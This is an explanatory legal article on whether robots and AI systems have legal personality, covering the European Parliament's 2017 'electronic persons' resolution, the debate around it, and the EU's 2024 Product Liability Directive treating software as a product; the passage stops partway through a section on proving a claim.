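# What laws and official texts say about the legal status of robots and AI, and what they enforce

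## Legal persons, and how to tell whether a text binds anyone

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Every human being and every company is a legal person, but AI systems and robots currently are not. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, writes in *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. When an AI system causes harm, the injured party has to find a human being or a company to hold liable.

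News reports have often suggested that governments have made robots "electronic persons", citizens, residents or holders of rights. Most of these reports are based on a real document or event, but only some of those documents and events change what a court would do. They include a statute, a ministry's advice to manufacturers, a vote in a parliament that cannot pass laws by itself, and a certificate handed over on a stage.

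### A company and a car

When a small bakery trades as a company, the company owns the ovens, rents the shop and employs the staff, all in its own name. If a customer gets food poisoning, she sues the company, and if she wins, the company pays out of its own account. The shareholders normally lose no more than they put in, which is called limited liability. According to the Law Commission, English law makes this conditional on the company registering with the state, disclosing its directors and the people with significant control over it, and filing accounts every year.

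A company can be a legal person without being alive or intelligent. The Law Commission treats legal personality as something legal systems create, a bundle of rights and obligations that can differ from one kind of person to another. Companies, for example, do not have all the rights that human beings have. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand also have a form of legal personality. The concept therefore allows a legislature to make a robot a legal person, but the legislature would have to decide which rights and obligations the robot had and where its money came from. A robot that owned nothing could not pay compensation, and the Law Commission lists the difficulty of giving AI systems funds and assets among the reasons against making them legal persons.

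A car can cause serious damage, but it is legally a thing. It cannot own property or be sued, so the law puts duties on the people responsible for it. In Germany, most of these duties fall on the "holder", roughly the person who keeps and runs the car. The *Gesetz über die Pflichtversicherung für Kraftfahrzeughalter* (1965), the German compulsory insurance act, requires the holder to buy a policy that covers the holder, the owner and the driver.

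Self-driving cars have not changed this. When German legislators first wrote rules for highly automated cars, they mainly kept the old framework of strict liability and insurance, according to *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (2018). They have since extended it, but nobody proposed making the car itself liable. If a car has an autonomous driving function, the insurance policy must also cover the "technical supervisor", a person who oversees the vehicle.

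### Four ideas that news reports merge

An entity has legal personality if it can hold property and go to court. Citizenship ties a person to a particular state and usually brings the right to live there, carry its passport and, for adults, vote. A French tourist in Japan is a legal person there, able to buy a camera and sue the shop if it is broken, without being a Japanese citizen. A company can likewise own property without having a vote. A certificate of citizenship therefore does not by itself establish that the holder can open a bank account.

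In ethics, a being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. A dog can suffer, and most people think it is wrong to torture one, but its owner can legally sell it. A company has legal personality, though nobody supposes that it feels anything. The two ideas get confused in discussions of AI, partly because some theorists would make awareness a condition for legal personality, along with autonomy and intentionality, as the Law Commission reports. That is a proposal about which AI systems ought to qualify, and legislators never required companies or the river to meet those conditions.

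Lawmakers often put a new machine into an old category for a single purpose, so that existing rules will apply to it. German traffic law applies the rules for bicycles to electric bikes whose motor cuts out at 25 kilometres per hour, and South Korean law treats some outdoor robots as pedestrians. Such rules determine where the machine may travel, but not who owns it or who pays if it runs someone over, and they give the machine no rights.

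### From statute to ceremony

The documents behind the headlines fall into seven kinds. Roughly from strongest to weakest, they are:

1. A statute. A national or state legislature passes it, it binds everyone who falls within its terms, and courts and authorities enforce it.
2. An EU regulation. Under Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in all member states, with no national law in between.
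3. An EU directive. This binds member states to a result and leaves them to choose the form and the method. They have to transpose it, that is, turn it into national law, as EUR-Lex's *EU legal instruments* explains.
4. A court judgment. It binds the parties to the case. Its effect on everyone else depends on how high the court sits and on whether the country's courts must follow earlier rulings.
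5. A ministry guideline. Officials use it to tell firms what they expect.
6. A parliamentary resolution. Members vote to state an opinion, or to ask some other body to act.
7. A ceremony. A minister or a mayor presents a machine with a title or a document.

Statutes, regulations, directives and judgments are binding instruments, which create duties that a court or an authority can enforce. Guidelines and resolutions are soft law, which sets out expectations but carries no penalty of its own. A ceremonial grant of legal status is made for publicity or symbolism and changes no one's rights unless a binding instrument backs it.

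The order shows how directly a text reaches an ordinary person or firm, not which text prevails in a conflict. An EU regulation overrides conflicting national rules, which stop operating, as DNB, the Dutch central bank, explains. A directive can be as demanding as any statute once member states write it into national law, but that takes time. The EU adopted its new Product Liability Directive in October 2024, and the German government's bill to carry it out, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reached the Bundestag, the German parliament, in February 2026.

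In EU law, the content of an act decides its class, whatever its title, as Riesenhuber writes in *Legal Instruments of the EU (Others)*. Article 288 lists five kinds of act: regulations, directives, decisions, recommendations and opinions. Recommendations and opinions have no binding force. Resolutions of the European Parliament are not on the list, and under Article 289 the Parliament ordinarily legislates jointly with the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. In its 2017 resolution on "electronic persons", the Parliament could therefore ask for a new legal status but could not create one.

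Soft law can still matter. Arnull's *EU Recommendations and Judicial Review* discusses a case in which Belgium challenged the validity of a recommendation before the EU's highest court. A guideline can also serve as evidence when a court decides whether a manufacturer took reasonable care. A manufacturer that ignored its own ministry's safety guideline will probably have to explain why, though any penalty would come from negligence law rather than from the guideline.

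### Four questions, tried on car insurance

Four questions sort out most claims about the legal status of a machine:

- Who issued the text, and under what power?
- Whom does it address?
- Is the wording "shall" or "may"?
- Who can impose what sanction on someone who disobeys?

"Must" counts as "shall". "Should" and "could" sit much closer to "may".

Compulsory car insurance in Britain is a clear example of a binding rule. The requirement is in *Part VI Third-Party Liabilities* of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which the UK Parliament passed under its general power to make law. Under section 143, "a person" "must not" use a motor vehicle on a road or other public place without insurance, or cause or permit someone else to do so. Under section 144A, the registered keeper commits an offence if the car is uninsured, even when nobody is driving it, unless an exception applies, such as the keeper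 having properly declared the car off the road. There are also exemptions from the insurance requirement, including for cars that belong to councils or the police and are under the owner's control. An employee who drives an uninsured company car has a defence if he had no reason to suspect it was uninsured.

The police can give an uninsured driver a fixed penalty of £300 and six penalty points, according to the government's guidance page *Vehicle insurance*. A court can impose an unlimited fine and a driving ban. The police can also seize the car and in some cases destroy it, which is an action against the owner's property and not a punishment of the car. A registered keeper may receive a separate £100 penalty notice, with 21 days to pay before a prosecution can start.

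In *Monk v Warbey* (1935), the court held that failure to insure a car is a civil wrong as well as a crime, so victims can sue over it. Insurance Law Monthly's *The statutory tort in Monk v Warbey* points out that this makes no difference to the user of the car, who is liable to the victim anyway. The ruling matters for a friend who lent out the uninsured car, because the victim can now sue the friend too.

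The same four questions have different answers for the EU law on the subject. Under Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009), each member state "shall" take all appropriate measures to ensure that insurance covers liability for the vehicles based in its territory. The wording is as strict as the British wording, but it binds states. A driver in Munich is bound instead by the German compulsory insurance act, which requires the holder to insure the vehicle (§ 1) and forbids anyone to use an uninsured one (§ 6). If a member state fails in its duty under the directive, the European Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can fine it.

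The European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble to the same directive that national law "should" provide for compulsory insurance, and that the system "could" be extended to vehicles from other countries. A preamble explains the purpose of a law and creates no duties. Anyone who relied only on that part would wrongly conclude that car insurance in Europe was optional. With robots, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and quote a hopeful sentence from a preamble or a resolution as if it were an article of law.

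### Who pays after an accident

Suppose a car in Hamburg is driving itself, and the person at the wheel is using the automated function as the maker intended. The car turns across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. The company that built the car and put it on the market is its developer, as the word is used for AI systems generally. The holder, who runs the car in daily use, is its operator. Whether the cyclist is compensated, and by whom, depends on which kind of liability his lawyer relies on.

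Fault liability is a duty to pay for harm caused by one's own carelessness or intent. Normally the victim has to prove fault. The lawyer would look at the driver first, and section 18 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act* helps the cyclist by making the driver liable unless the driver was not at fault. If the driver did nothing wrong, only the developer is left. The Law Commission discusses a similar case in English law, in which a thoroughly tested household robot injures an infant and nobody can find out why. A court might well find the harm foreseeable, since even very small risks count and the exact mechanism need not be predictable. But if the developer took all reasonable precautions, it breached no duty, and the family would recover nothing from it. Even where somebody was careless, proving it would probably require expensive experts and technical details that may be trade secrets.

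Strict liability applies whether or not anyone was careless. Under section 7 of the German act, the holder must compensate anyone the car injures during its operation, unless the cause was force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster. The cyclist has to show that the car injured him and what the injury cost. He may get less if he was careless himself. The holder normally owes at most €5 million for all the deaths and injuries in one accident, but section 12 raises the limit to €10 million where the damage comes from the use of an automated driving function. To recover more than the limit, the cyclist must prove fault.

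Product liability is the maker's duty to pay for harm from a defective product. The cyclist would have to show that the car was defective and that the defect broke his leg, but not that any engineer had been careless. European countries introduced this kind of liability from the 1980s, about fifty years after *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case in which a woman found a snail in her ginger beer and the courts allowed a claim in negligence against the producer. According to the Law Commission, the reasoning was that producers had become remote from the people who used their goods, and that the law should put the cost on whoever could best reduce the harm and insure against it. A victim who cannot claim from the producer may be able to claim from the importer, or sometimes from the supplier. In the Hamburg accident, the argument would be about the driving software. *Product liability extended*,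 from the German chamber of commerce federation DIHK, notes that the new EU rules count software and AI systems as products.

All of this assumes that someone can identify the car. If it drives off and nobody took the number, the cyclist can turn to a compensation fund for victims whom no insurer pays. Under § 12 of the German compulsory insurance act, the fund also pays when the car had no insurance, or when the insurer refuses to pay because the driver hit the cyclist on purpose. The cyclist must first make a credible case that he cannot get the money from the holder, the owner, the driver or an insurer. Motor insurers finance the fund through compulsory contributions, and the fund can try to recover what it has spent from whoever was liable.

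## The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on "electronic persons"

In 2017 the European Parliament voted to ask the European Commission, which drafts nearly all EU legislation, for a legislative proposal on robots. The best-known claim about robots and the law is that the EU made them "electronic persons" that year, or came close to it. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), for example, reported that a European Parliament report had called for robots to receive "electronic personalities". Gizmodo captioned a photograph of a humanoid robot with what it could become "under a proposed EU law", although nobody had proposed one.

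The European Parliament passed the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), has 68 numbered paragraphs and a long annex, and deals with drones, surgeons' training and jobs as well as liability. The phrase "electronic persons" occurs once, in the last item of a list in paragraph 59. Journalists had picked out "personhood" even before the full Parliament voted. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) called this a great shame, because the committee's report had so much else in it.

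### A request to the Commission

Parliament acted under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a majority of all members (376 of 751 in 2017) ask the Commission to propose a law they think the EU needs. The Commission may decline but must tell Parliament why. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) described the vote as a formal request for a legislative proposal.

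Parliament sent the 2017 resolution to the Commission and the Council and attached no penalties to it, so a manufacturer could ignore it without breaking any law. The request would have created duties for robot makers that national courts could enforce only after the Commission drafted a directive, Parliament and the Council agreed on it, and each member state transposed it into national law.

The request was also narrower than the headlines suggested, because Parliament asked the Commission to study electronic personality, not to propose it. In paragraph 65, Parliament asked for a directive following the recommendations in the annex, which cover a definition of smart robots, a register, compulsory insurance backed by a fund, and access to source code after accidents. The recommendations do not include a legal status for robots. That appears only in paragraph 59, where Parliament asked the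 Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of "all possible legal solutions" when assessing the impact of its future law.

At a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018, the EU law specialist Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to give robots legal personality, as RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) recounts. Parliament wanted to base the directive on Article 114 of the treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the single market. According to the post, that article might one day provide a legal basis, but an entirely new body of EU civil law for robots would be difficult to achieve.

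### The six options in paragraph 59

The options that Parliament asked the Commission to study were:

- (a) Producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to buy insurance, as car owners do.
- (b) A compensation fund would pay where insurance did not, and would have some further use as well.
- (c) The manufacturer, programmer, owner or user would get limited liability in return for paying into a compensation fund or jointly taking out insurance.
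- (d) Legislators would choose between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot. They would also choose between a single payment when the robot goes on sale and regular payments during its lifetime.
- (e) Each robot would have a number in an EU register. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the names of the contributors and the limits of its liability for damage to property.
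- (f) "In the long run", at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons, responsible for making good any damage they cause. Electronic personality would "possibly" apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with other people.

Suppose a delivery robot that has learned its routes from experience runs into a pedestrian, breaking her wrist and her laptop. With (a) and (e) in force, she uses the number on the robot's side to find out who is responsible for it, and claims from an insurer. If the owner never bought insurance, she claims from the fund under (b). In both cases, the robot is still legally a thing, like a car.

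If option (f) were in force, the robot would have electronic personality and the pedestrian could claim against it directly. But unless the robot earned its own money, her compensation would still have to come from the insurance or the fund in the earlier options.

Parliament was much firmer about insurance than about legal personality. In the annex, it recommended that the EU "should" establish a compulsory insurance scheme, with a fund for cases that no insurance covers. It noted in paragraph 57 that motor insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas robot insurance should take into account everyone in the chain who might be responsible. In the pedestrian's case, that could mean the manufacturer, the company that wrote the navigation software, the supermarket that owns the robot and the employee who trained it.

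Paragraph 56 limits what the options could mean. It says that, for the time being at least, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". The wording is strong, but a resolution cannot bind anyone. Members approved that sentence in the same vote as paragraph 59, so it is hard to argue that Parliament had just made robots responsible.

In paragraph 52, Parliament said that, except for damage to property, the future law should not restrict the type or extent of damages, or the forms of compensation, merely because a machine caused the harm. The pedestrian should therefore get as much for her wrist as if a human courier had run into her, but a legislature that followed the resolution could cap what she gets for the laptop.

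Option (c) complicates this. Parliament offered limited liability to people who pay into a fund, and did not say in (c) that the limit would apply only to property damage. A manufacturer's lawyer might argue that paragraph 52 did not rule out a cap even for the wrist injury, since the cap applied because the manufacturer had paid into the fund, not because a robot caused the harm. Members probably had only property in mind, because they mentioned limits for "damage to property" in (e), but the Commission would have had to settle the point. A cap on liability may also weaken a manufacturer's reason to take care.

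### How the text changed between 2016 and 2017

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots and AI in January 2015. Its rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, was Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg. Her first version, the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), came out on 31 May 2016 and went much further than the resolution that passed.

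| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | Would have "specific rights and obligations" | Would be "responsible for making good any damage", "in the long run" |
| Effect of a robot's greater autonomy | Other parties bear less responsibility | The robot's trainer bears more responsibility |
| Who is responsible for now | No statement | "A human and not a robot" |
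| Basis of liability | Strict liability as a rule | The Commission evaluates strict liability and "risk management" |
| Extra use of the compensation fund | Investments, donations and payments to robots for their services | Deleted |
| Reason for new rules | To settle how a machine can be responsible, "partly or entirely" | To clarify the liability of "various actors" |

In the second row, the final version reverses the draft. Under the draft, a manufacturer could have argued that it should pay less because its robot had learned so well. In the final version, more learning and longer training increase the responsibility of whoever trained the robot. Members removed the inference that a robot's autonomy reduces people's liability, but they kept the general principle that liability should be proportional to the instructions given to the robot and to its autonomy, which is vague enough to cause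 arguments.

Delvaux had written that the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation "but also" allow financial operations in the interests of the robot. The second half was the part closest to giving a robot property of its own. Members cut it but left "not only" in place, so option (b) in the adopted text is an incomplete sentence.

One change to the draft did not help victims. The draft would have made strict liability the rule, but the final text left the Commission to choose between strict liability and a risk management approach, which places liability on the person best able to minimise the risk and deal with its consequences. That person may be easy to identify for a delivery robot but much harder to identify for a system that several companies have trained.

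Members had softened the reasoning before the full Parliament voted. In the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee tabled on 27 January, the recitals (the lettered statements of reasons at the start of a resolution) no longer described the legal status of robots as an increasingly urgent question. The committee had also removed a passage on whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects.

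News coverage began with the 2016 draft. Fortune (2016) reported its proposal for "specific rights and obligations" that June. The article also reported that the VDMA, a German industry association whose members include Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, thought the plans were too complicated and came too early. Anyone who read about the draft and then heard in 2017 that Parliament had passed it could easily have thought that Parliament had voted for robot rights.

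### The charter for engineers

The resolution's annex includes a Charter on Robotics, which contains a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and "licences" for designers and users. Much of the charter is worded like law. Under the licence for users, people are "not permitted" to turn a robot into a weapon. Designers should build in kill switches, make a robot's decisions traceable, and get a positive opinion from an ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment.

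Parliament described the engineers' code as "voluntary" in its preamble. It also wanted the code to treat "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". Someone who builds a robot with no off switch violates the designers' licence but faces no consequence under it.

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, examined the charter's legal force in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study that the Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned. She explained that ethical codes of this type usually bind only those who agree to them, and that the usual penalty for a breach is exclusion from the group. A code can become enforceable if the parties put it into a contract. The licences would work in the same way. A hospital that bought a robot could write the designers' obligations into the purchase contract and sue if the designers broke them.

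Her French examples show why that step matters. In 1993, France's highest civil court ruled that a company that had not followed a code of practice did not have to meet obligations absent from its contract. Some French professional codes are binding, but only once the government has published a decree. She also thought it confusing to combine codes and licences of different legal force under a charter with no legal status.

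### The case for a new status

Parliament's reasons for changing the law are in recitals AB to AI. Existing rules work where the victim can trace the harm to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it. But a robot that learns from its own experience may do something nobody foresaw. If the manufacturer built the delivery robot carefully and the supermarket used it as instructed, the pedestrian would have nobody to blame. Parliament concluded that the traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible for providing compensation".

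Parliament thought that product liability law would not necessarily help someone injured by a robot. The 1985 EU directive, then in force, left the burden of proof on the injured person. Members also thought that the directive covered only manufacturing defects, not harm resulting from a robot's unpredictable learning.

Parliament saw a similar gap in contract law. The traditional rules may not fit a machine that can choose whom to deal with, negotiate the terms and conclude the contract. Compulsory insurance does not solve this problem, because the dispute is about who has to honour the contract. The problem may be the best reason to look beyond insurance, but a legislature could also solve it by treating every contract the robot makes as its owner's.

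Supporters of electronic personality compared it to company status. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, quoted the Milan lawyer Stefania Lucchetti, who thought the current practice of holding the manufacturer or owner liable would stop working once robots were fully autonomous. She said the EU should then give robots a legal personality "like companies have". Supporters trace the idea of such legal personality to the 13th century, when Pope Innocent IV granted personhood to monasteries. They suggested compulsory insurance, paid for from the wealth a robot built up over its working life. Lucchetti added that none of this would mean a robot was conscious or could marry.

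The gap exists where the victim has to prove fault, but Parliament overstated it. Parliament acknowledged in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable, as the holder of the self-driving car in Hamburg is. Nevejans also read the 1985 directive more broadly than Parliament did, and thought it could apply if a producer gave too little warning about an autonomous robot or if the robot's safety systems were deficient.

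A gap in liability shows only that the law should specify who pays. A legislature can make the owner or producer liable as easily as the robot, and the owner or producer is more likely to have money.

It was also unclear which robots would qualify. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". Nevejans objected that autonomous robots decide in response to what their sensors pick up, which is an external influence. A post on RENFORCE Blog raised a further problem, which was what counts as a decision. The Game of Life, a simulation in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, could also be described as taking decisions. A court would need a more precise definition to determine whether the delivery robot was a person.

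### Nevejans's study

Nevejans finished her study in October 2016, so she was criticising the draft, which contained the phrase "specific rights and obligations". She rejected electronic personality outright but welcomed the plan for special liability rules.

Her main argument compares robots with companies, which can act in law because human beings represent them. If a human being also represents the robot, she wrote, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If nobody does, a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own would have to act in law itself, which she considered impossible and likely to remain so for a long time.

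The first half of this argument is incomplete. Companies also have people behind them, but company status is still useful because it gives shareholders limited liability. Electronic personhood could protect manufacturers in the same way. This protection would give the status a purpose, but it is also the best reason for accident victims to worry about it.

She also objected that the status would bring rights with it. Nobody would have a reason to buy a military robot that could refuse to cross a minefield, she argued, or a care robot that could demand a salary before looking after an elderly patient. The worry about salaries had some basis in 2016, since Delvaux's draft mentioned payments to robots for their services. It is weaker against the resolution, because members had removed both those payments and the words "specific rights". Legal personality also does not have to include human rights,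 as companies show.

Her practical argument is stronger. She argued that electronic personality was mainly meant to compensate victims, and that insurance, perhaps backed by a fund, would do that far more effectively. She wanted the phrase "robots' liability" banned from the future law because it suggests that the robot might pay. She preferred "vicarious liability for the robot", which means that someone else is responsible for what the robot does.

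She said the programmer should pay if the harm comes from an application written for a robot with open-source software. The designer or producer should pay if it comes from the design or production, and the user or owner should pay if it happens while the robot is in use or still learning.

She accepted that this could be difficult. A self-learning robot that advertises products might spend a month in each of six shops and then injure a customer in the seventh, and nobody could tell where it had learned the dangerous behaviour. She argued that the company renting out the robot should remain liable unless evidence pointed to someone else. The customer could then sue that company without anyone having to work out what the robot had learned in each shop.

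Nevejans also foresaw a problem with any regime that covered only "smart autonomous" robots, whether or not it gave them legal personality. Each side would argue for whichever rules suited it, and the court would have to hear experts on the machine's abilities before it could consider the accident. She suggested applying the same rules to all robots.

### The open letter and Delvaux's replies

In spring 2018, while the Commission was working on its AI strategy, Nevejans organised an open letter against electronic personality. Her appeal for support, in SIDO's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), described the resolution as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots". This overstated what Parliament had voted for, although she reproduced paragraph 59(f) below her signature so that readers could check. The letter had 156 signatories from 14 countries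 when it became public in April, and 257 signatories by 8 June. They included computer scientists, law professors and chief executives.

The signatories disputed the premise that nobody could prove liability for a self-learning robot. They thought that Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and that its view of robots was "distorted by Science-Fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements", as quoted by Gizmodo. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) quoted them as saying the status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

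The signatories then considered three models for a robot's legal status. Under the natural person model, a robot would hold human rights such as dignity and citizenship, which they thought would contradict European human rights law. They rejected the company model because it presupposes human beings who direct the legal person. They also rejected the English-style trust, in which trustees manage property for someone else's benefit.

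James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that the human rights argument was circular, because it amounted to saying that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. He agreed that robots at the time had no moral standing, but did not want to rule out moral standing for future ones. The argument also has little to do with paragraph 59(f), where Parliament mentioned responsibility for damage but no rights.

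The objection about manufacturers is more serious. "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers," Nevejans told Delcker. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who signed the letter, called Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed, agreed that legal personhood would create the wrong incentives. She added that cats also make autonomous decisions but aren't held legally responsible for them.

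It is less clear whether manufacturers were behind the idea. Delcker reported that some supported it, but the VDMA had criticised the 2016 draft. The resolution did not say that a robot's liability would replace its manufacturer's. Nevejans and Sharkey were predicting what would happen if a legislature combined (f) with the limited liability in (c), and their prediction was reasonable.

Delvaux answered on 13 April 2018. According to Hansens's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said that the report did not call for a legal status and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of one. She complained that the experts had read only part of it, which surprised her because some of them had apparently contributed to the preparatory work. She preferred the risk-based approach in paragraph 53, which places liability on the person best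 placed to prevent the harm. She also said "There is no way a robot should be treated like a human being" in Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018).

She was right about the resolution, but her own draft had called for rules on how a machine could be partly or entirely responsible and had used the words "rights and obligations", so her critics had not invented the idea. She also told Delcker that she had wanted to start a public debate, that she was not sure legal personality was a good idea, and that Parliament might conclude it was not. One person who attended the Utrecht seminar signed the letter but drew a milder conclusion, that members should have drafted paragraph 59(f) more cautiously and after much more thorough study.

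The two sides disagreed more about whether the law needed changing than about who should pay. Delvaux was increasingly convinced that existing legislation could not deal with self-learning machines. Delcker reported that the signatories considered the EU's existing civil law rules sufficient. Nevejans had been less confident in those rules in 2016, when she wrote that whole chapters of civil liability law might need rethinking.

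### What the Commission and Parliament did next

The Commission had replied to Parliament's resolution before the letter appeared. According to National Law Review, it published a paper on 16 May 2017 announcing initiatives on product liability and product safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. None of these measures requires a robot to be a legal person. When the Commission announced its approach to AI on 25 April 2018, it did not mention electronic personality.

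Parliament itself dropped the idea on 20 October 2020. In a new request under Article 225, on civil liability for AI, it stated that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality. It reasoned that harm caused by an AI system nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system. The attached draft regulation would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to buy insurance. According to its preamble, any change in the law should start by clarifying that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

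On the same day, in a separate resolution on intellectual property, members considered it inappropriate to give AI legal personality because doing so would affect the incentives of human creators. Neither the 2017 resolution nor the 2020 resolutions were binding, so Parliament had neither created electronic persons nor prohibited them. The Commission remained free to draft different legislation, and the directive that the EU adopted in 2024 makes companies liable for defective software.

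## What the European Union enacted instead

The European Union's binding rules on AI put every duty on a human being, a company or a public body. The Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, set up in 2018, had advised this approach almost a year before Parliament dropped electronic personality. The group concluded in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) that the law could compensate victims without making autonomous systems legal persons.

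### The expert group's reasons

The experts thought that harm from even a fully autonomous machine generally comes from a risk that some existing person or company has taken. Where it does not, they thought legislators would do better to place a new duty on a person than to create a new kind of legal person.

Their example was a self-driving car that is liable for accidents in place of its operator. It was unclear who would pay for the car's insurance or give it money of its own. If the car had too little money, victims would try to collect from whoever benefited from running it, just as creditors of a company without assets sometimes try to collect from its owners. If it had enough to pay what victims already receive, its legal personality would make no practical difference.

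This is a strong argument against using legal personality to compensate victims, and the experts applied it only to that question. They expressed no view on whether company law might one day let an AI system sit on a board.

The experts wanted stricter duties for people instead. They said that anyone who operates a machine that could do serious harm in a public place, such as a large drone, should be strictly liable. A hospital that gives a nurse's task to a robot should be liable for the robot as it would be for the nurse. Producers should be liable for defects that appear after the sale, as long as they still control the updates. Out-Law, a legal news service, led its coverage with the call for strict liability but noted that the experts saw no need to rewrite the existing rules. Bertolini and Episcopo criticised the report for grouping very different technologies together, and thought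 its distinction between high and low risk might cause legal uncertainty.

The EU has since enacted much of what the experts wanted for producers. It has not enacted strict liability for operators, which still depends on national laws such as Germany's rule for car holders.

### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, sets out the rules for producers and replaces the 1985 directive.

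Suppose a woman in Munich buys a new home robot in spring 2027. An American company built it, a Dutch company imported it and a German shop sold it to her. In August the American company sends out an update. The next morning the robot fails to detect her on the landing and drives into her legs, and she falls down the stairs and breaks her hip.

Under the 1985 directive, her lawyer might have had to argue about whether software was a product. Article 4 of the new directive includes software in its definition of a product. According to the preamble, software includes AI systems, whether they run on the robot or in the cloud. An online service that the robot needs for one of its functions, such as a voice assistant, counts as a component if the manufacturer controls it.

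The directive defines a manufacturer as "any natural or legal person" who develops or produces a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. The preamble says that AI developers should count as manufacturers. Importers, distributors and most of the other parties in the directive must also be natural or legal persons, and the robot appears in these definitions only as the product.

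The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. If the American company built a volunteer's free code into the robot, the company, not the volunteer, would be liable for a defect in that code. The directive also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, but it does not settle how this exclusion applies to chatbots. If a chatbot tells a user to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, the user will call the chatbot defective software, and the developer will probably reply that the answer was only information.

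### What makes a robot defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what the particular owner hoped for. A warning in the manual to keep clear of the robot on stairs would not by itself make an unsafe robot safe. The manufacturer must also allow for foreseeable lapses, such as an inattentive owner or a child climbing on the robot.

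In 2017, members of Parliament worried that the 1985 directive did not cover harm from a robot's unpredictable learning. Under the new directive, courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after the sale affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable" for harm that results. A preamble creates no duties, so a claimant would still have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. However, a judge would probably use the sentence to interpret Article 7.

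A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11 takes this defence away where the defect comes from something the manufacturer still controls:

- software, including updates and upgrades
- a connected digital service
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification of the product

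A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates, so the American company cannot argue that the robot was fine when it left the factory.

The manufacturer could also be liable for sending no update. The directive does not require updates, but a manufacturer that leaves a known security hole open may have to pay for resulting injuries. If a hacker used the hole to steer the robot into its owner, the manufacturer would owe her the full amount, because a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A court could reduce her compensation if she had carelessly ignored an update that would have closed the hole.

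The most important defence left to developers is that a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The expert group had wanted to abolish this defence for emerging digital technologies, but the EU kept it. It is hard to use because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. Still, it suits machine learning better than it suits most products, because a developer may be able to show that no known test would have revealed the defect.

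Member states may also depart from it. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, and Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A robot owner could therefore win a case in Finland that would fail in Germany.

### What the owner can claim

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. The woman's losses would divide as follows:

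| Loss | Can she recover it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Hospital bills and lost wages | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | As far as national law allows |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if medically recognised |
| A laptop she uses both for work and at home | Yes |
| Work files on the laptop | No |
| Family photographs on the laptop | Yes, unless she can restore them for free |
| The robot itself | No, but she may have a contract claim against the shop |
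| Camera footage that leaks from the robot | No, but data protection law may help |

The manufacturer cannot limit these claims in its terms of sale, and Article 15 also forbids national law from limiting them. A member state therefore could not adopt the 2017 idea of capping a manufacturer's liability in return for payments into a fund, at least for claims under this directive. The directive also removes the existing rule that claimants bear the first €500 of property damage themselves (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

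### Proving the claim

The woman still has the burden of proof. Her case could be hopeless without access to the software, so the directive helps her in several steps.

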